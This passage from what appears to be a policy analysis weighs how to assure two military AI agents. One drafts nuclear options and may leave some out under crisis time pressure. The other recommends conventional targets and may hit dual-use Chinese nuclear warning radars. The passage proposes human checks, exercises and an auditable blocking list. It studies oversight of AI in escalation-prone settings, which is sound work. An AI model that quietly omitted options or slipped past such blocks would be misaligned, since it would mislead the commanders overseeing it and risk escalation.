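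**The agent that drafts options for nuclear planners** needs two decisions because planners could use it in peacetime or in a crisis. In peacetime, they have weeks to check its work, lawyers review the result, and nothing happens until a president chooses an option, so added rules are enough. In a crisis, the agent's list might reach the STRATCOM commander within minutes, and staff would struggle to notice a missing option. The illustration excludes the agent from crisis use until exercises show that planners can spot such gaps. The agent could then move to surety-grade treatment.

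Kimball would make the ban permanent for adaptive targeting during a nuclear war. A supporter of Peters might accept the agent sooner, arguing that without it planners might not prepare a limited or non-nuclear option in time. An exercise comparing the options planners list with and without the agent could settle part of this dispute, but not whether getting options faster would make a president more willing to choose one. The agent also needs a technical barrier between its peacetime and crisis uses, since a written rule is unlikely to stop a tired officer from opening a familiar program.

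**The conventional planning agent** helps American commanders choose targets during a war over Taiwan. It has no role in American nuclear planning, but it could recommend destroying a Chinese radar that also warns of nuclear attack. If the radar were destroyed, China's leaders might expect a nuclear strike, especially if China has moved towards launching on warning.

The volume makes human review difficult. In Iran, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. If 1% of 1,000 targets had a nuclear role and a list of sensitive sites covered 90% of them, the list would still miss one such target a day. The illustration therefore applies added rules to the agent. It reserves surety-grade treatment for the small program that compares each target with the list, which engineers can audit fully. A match would block the strike until a senior officer with nuclear expertise approved it.

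This case divides assessors the most. One might choose ordinary testing, because delay could lead to deaths in a conventional war and the agent has no nuclear role. Another might want the whole agent certified, because a misread conventional strike seems more likely to lead to nuclear war than a faulty briefing in Nebraska. They disagree about how Chinese leaders would react, which assessors can't determine by testing the software.
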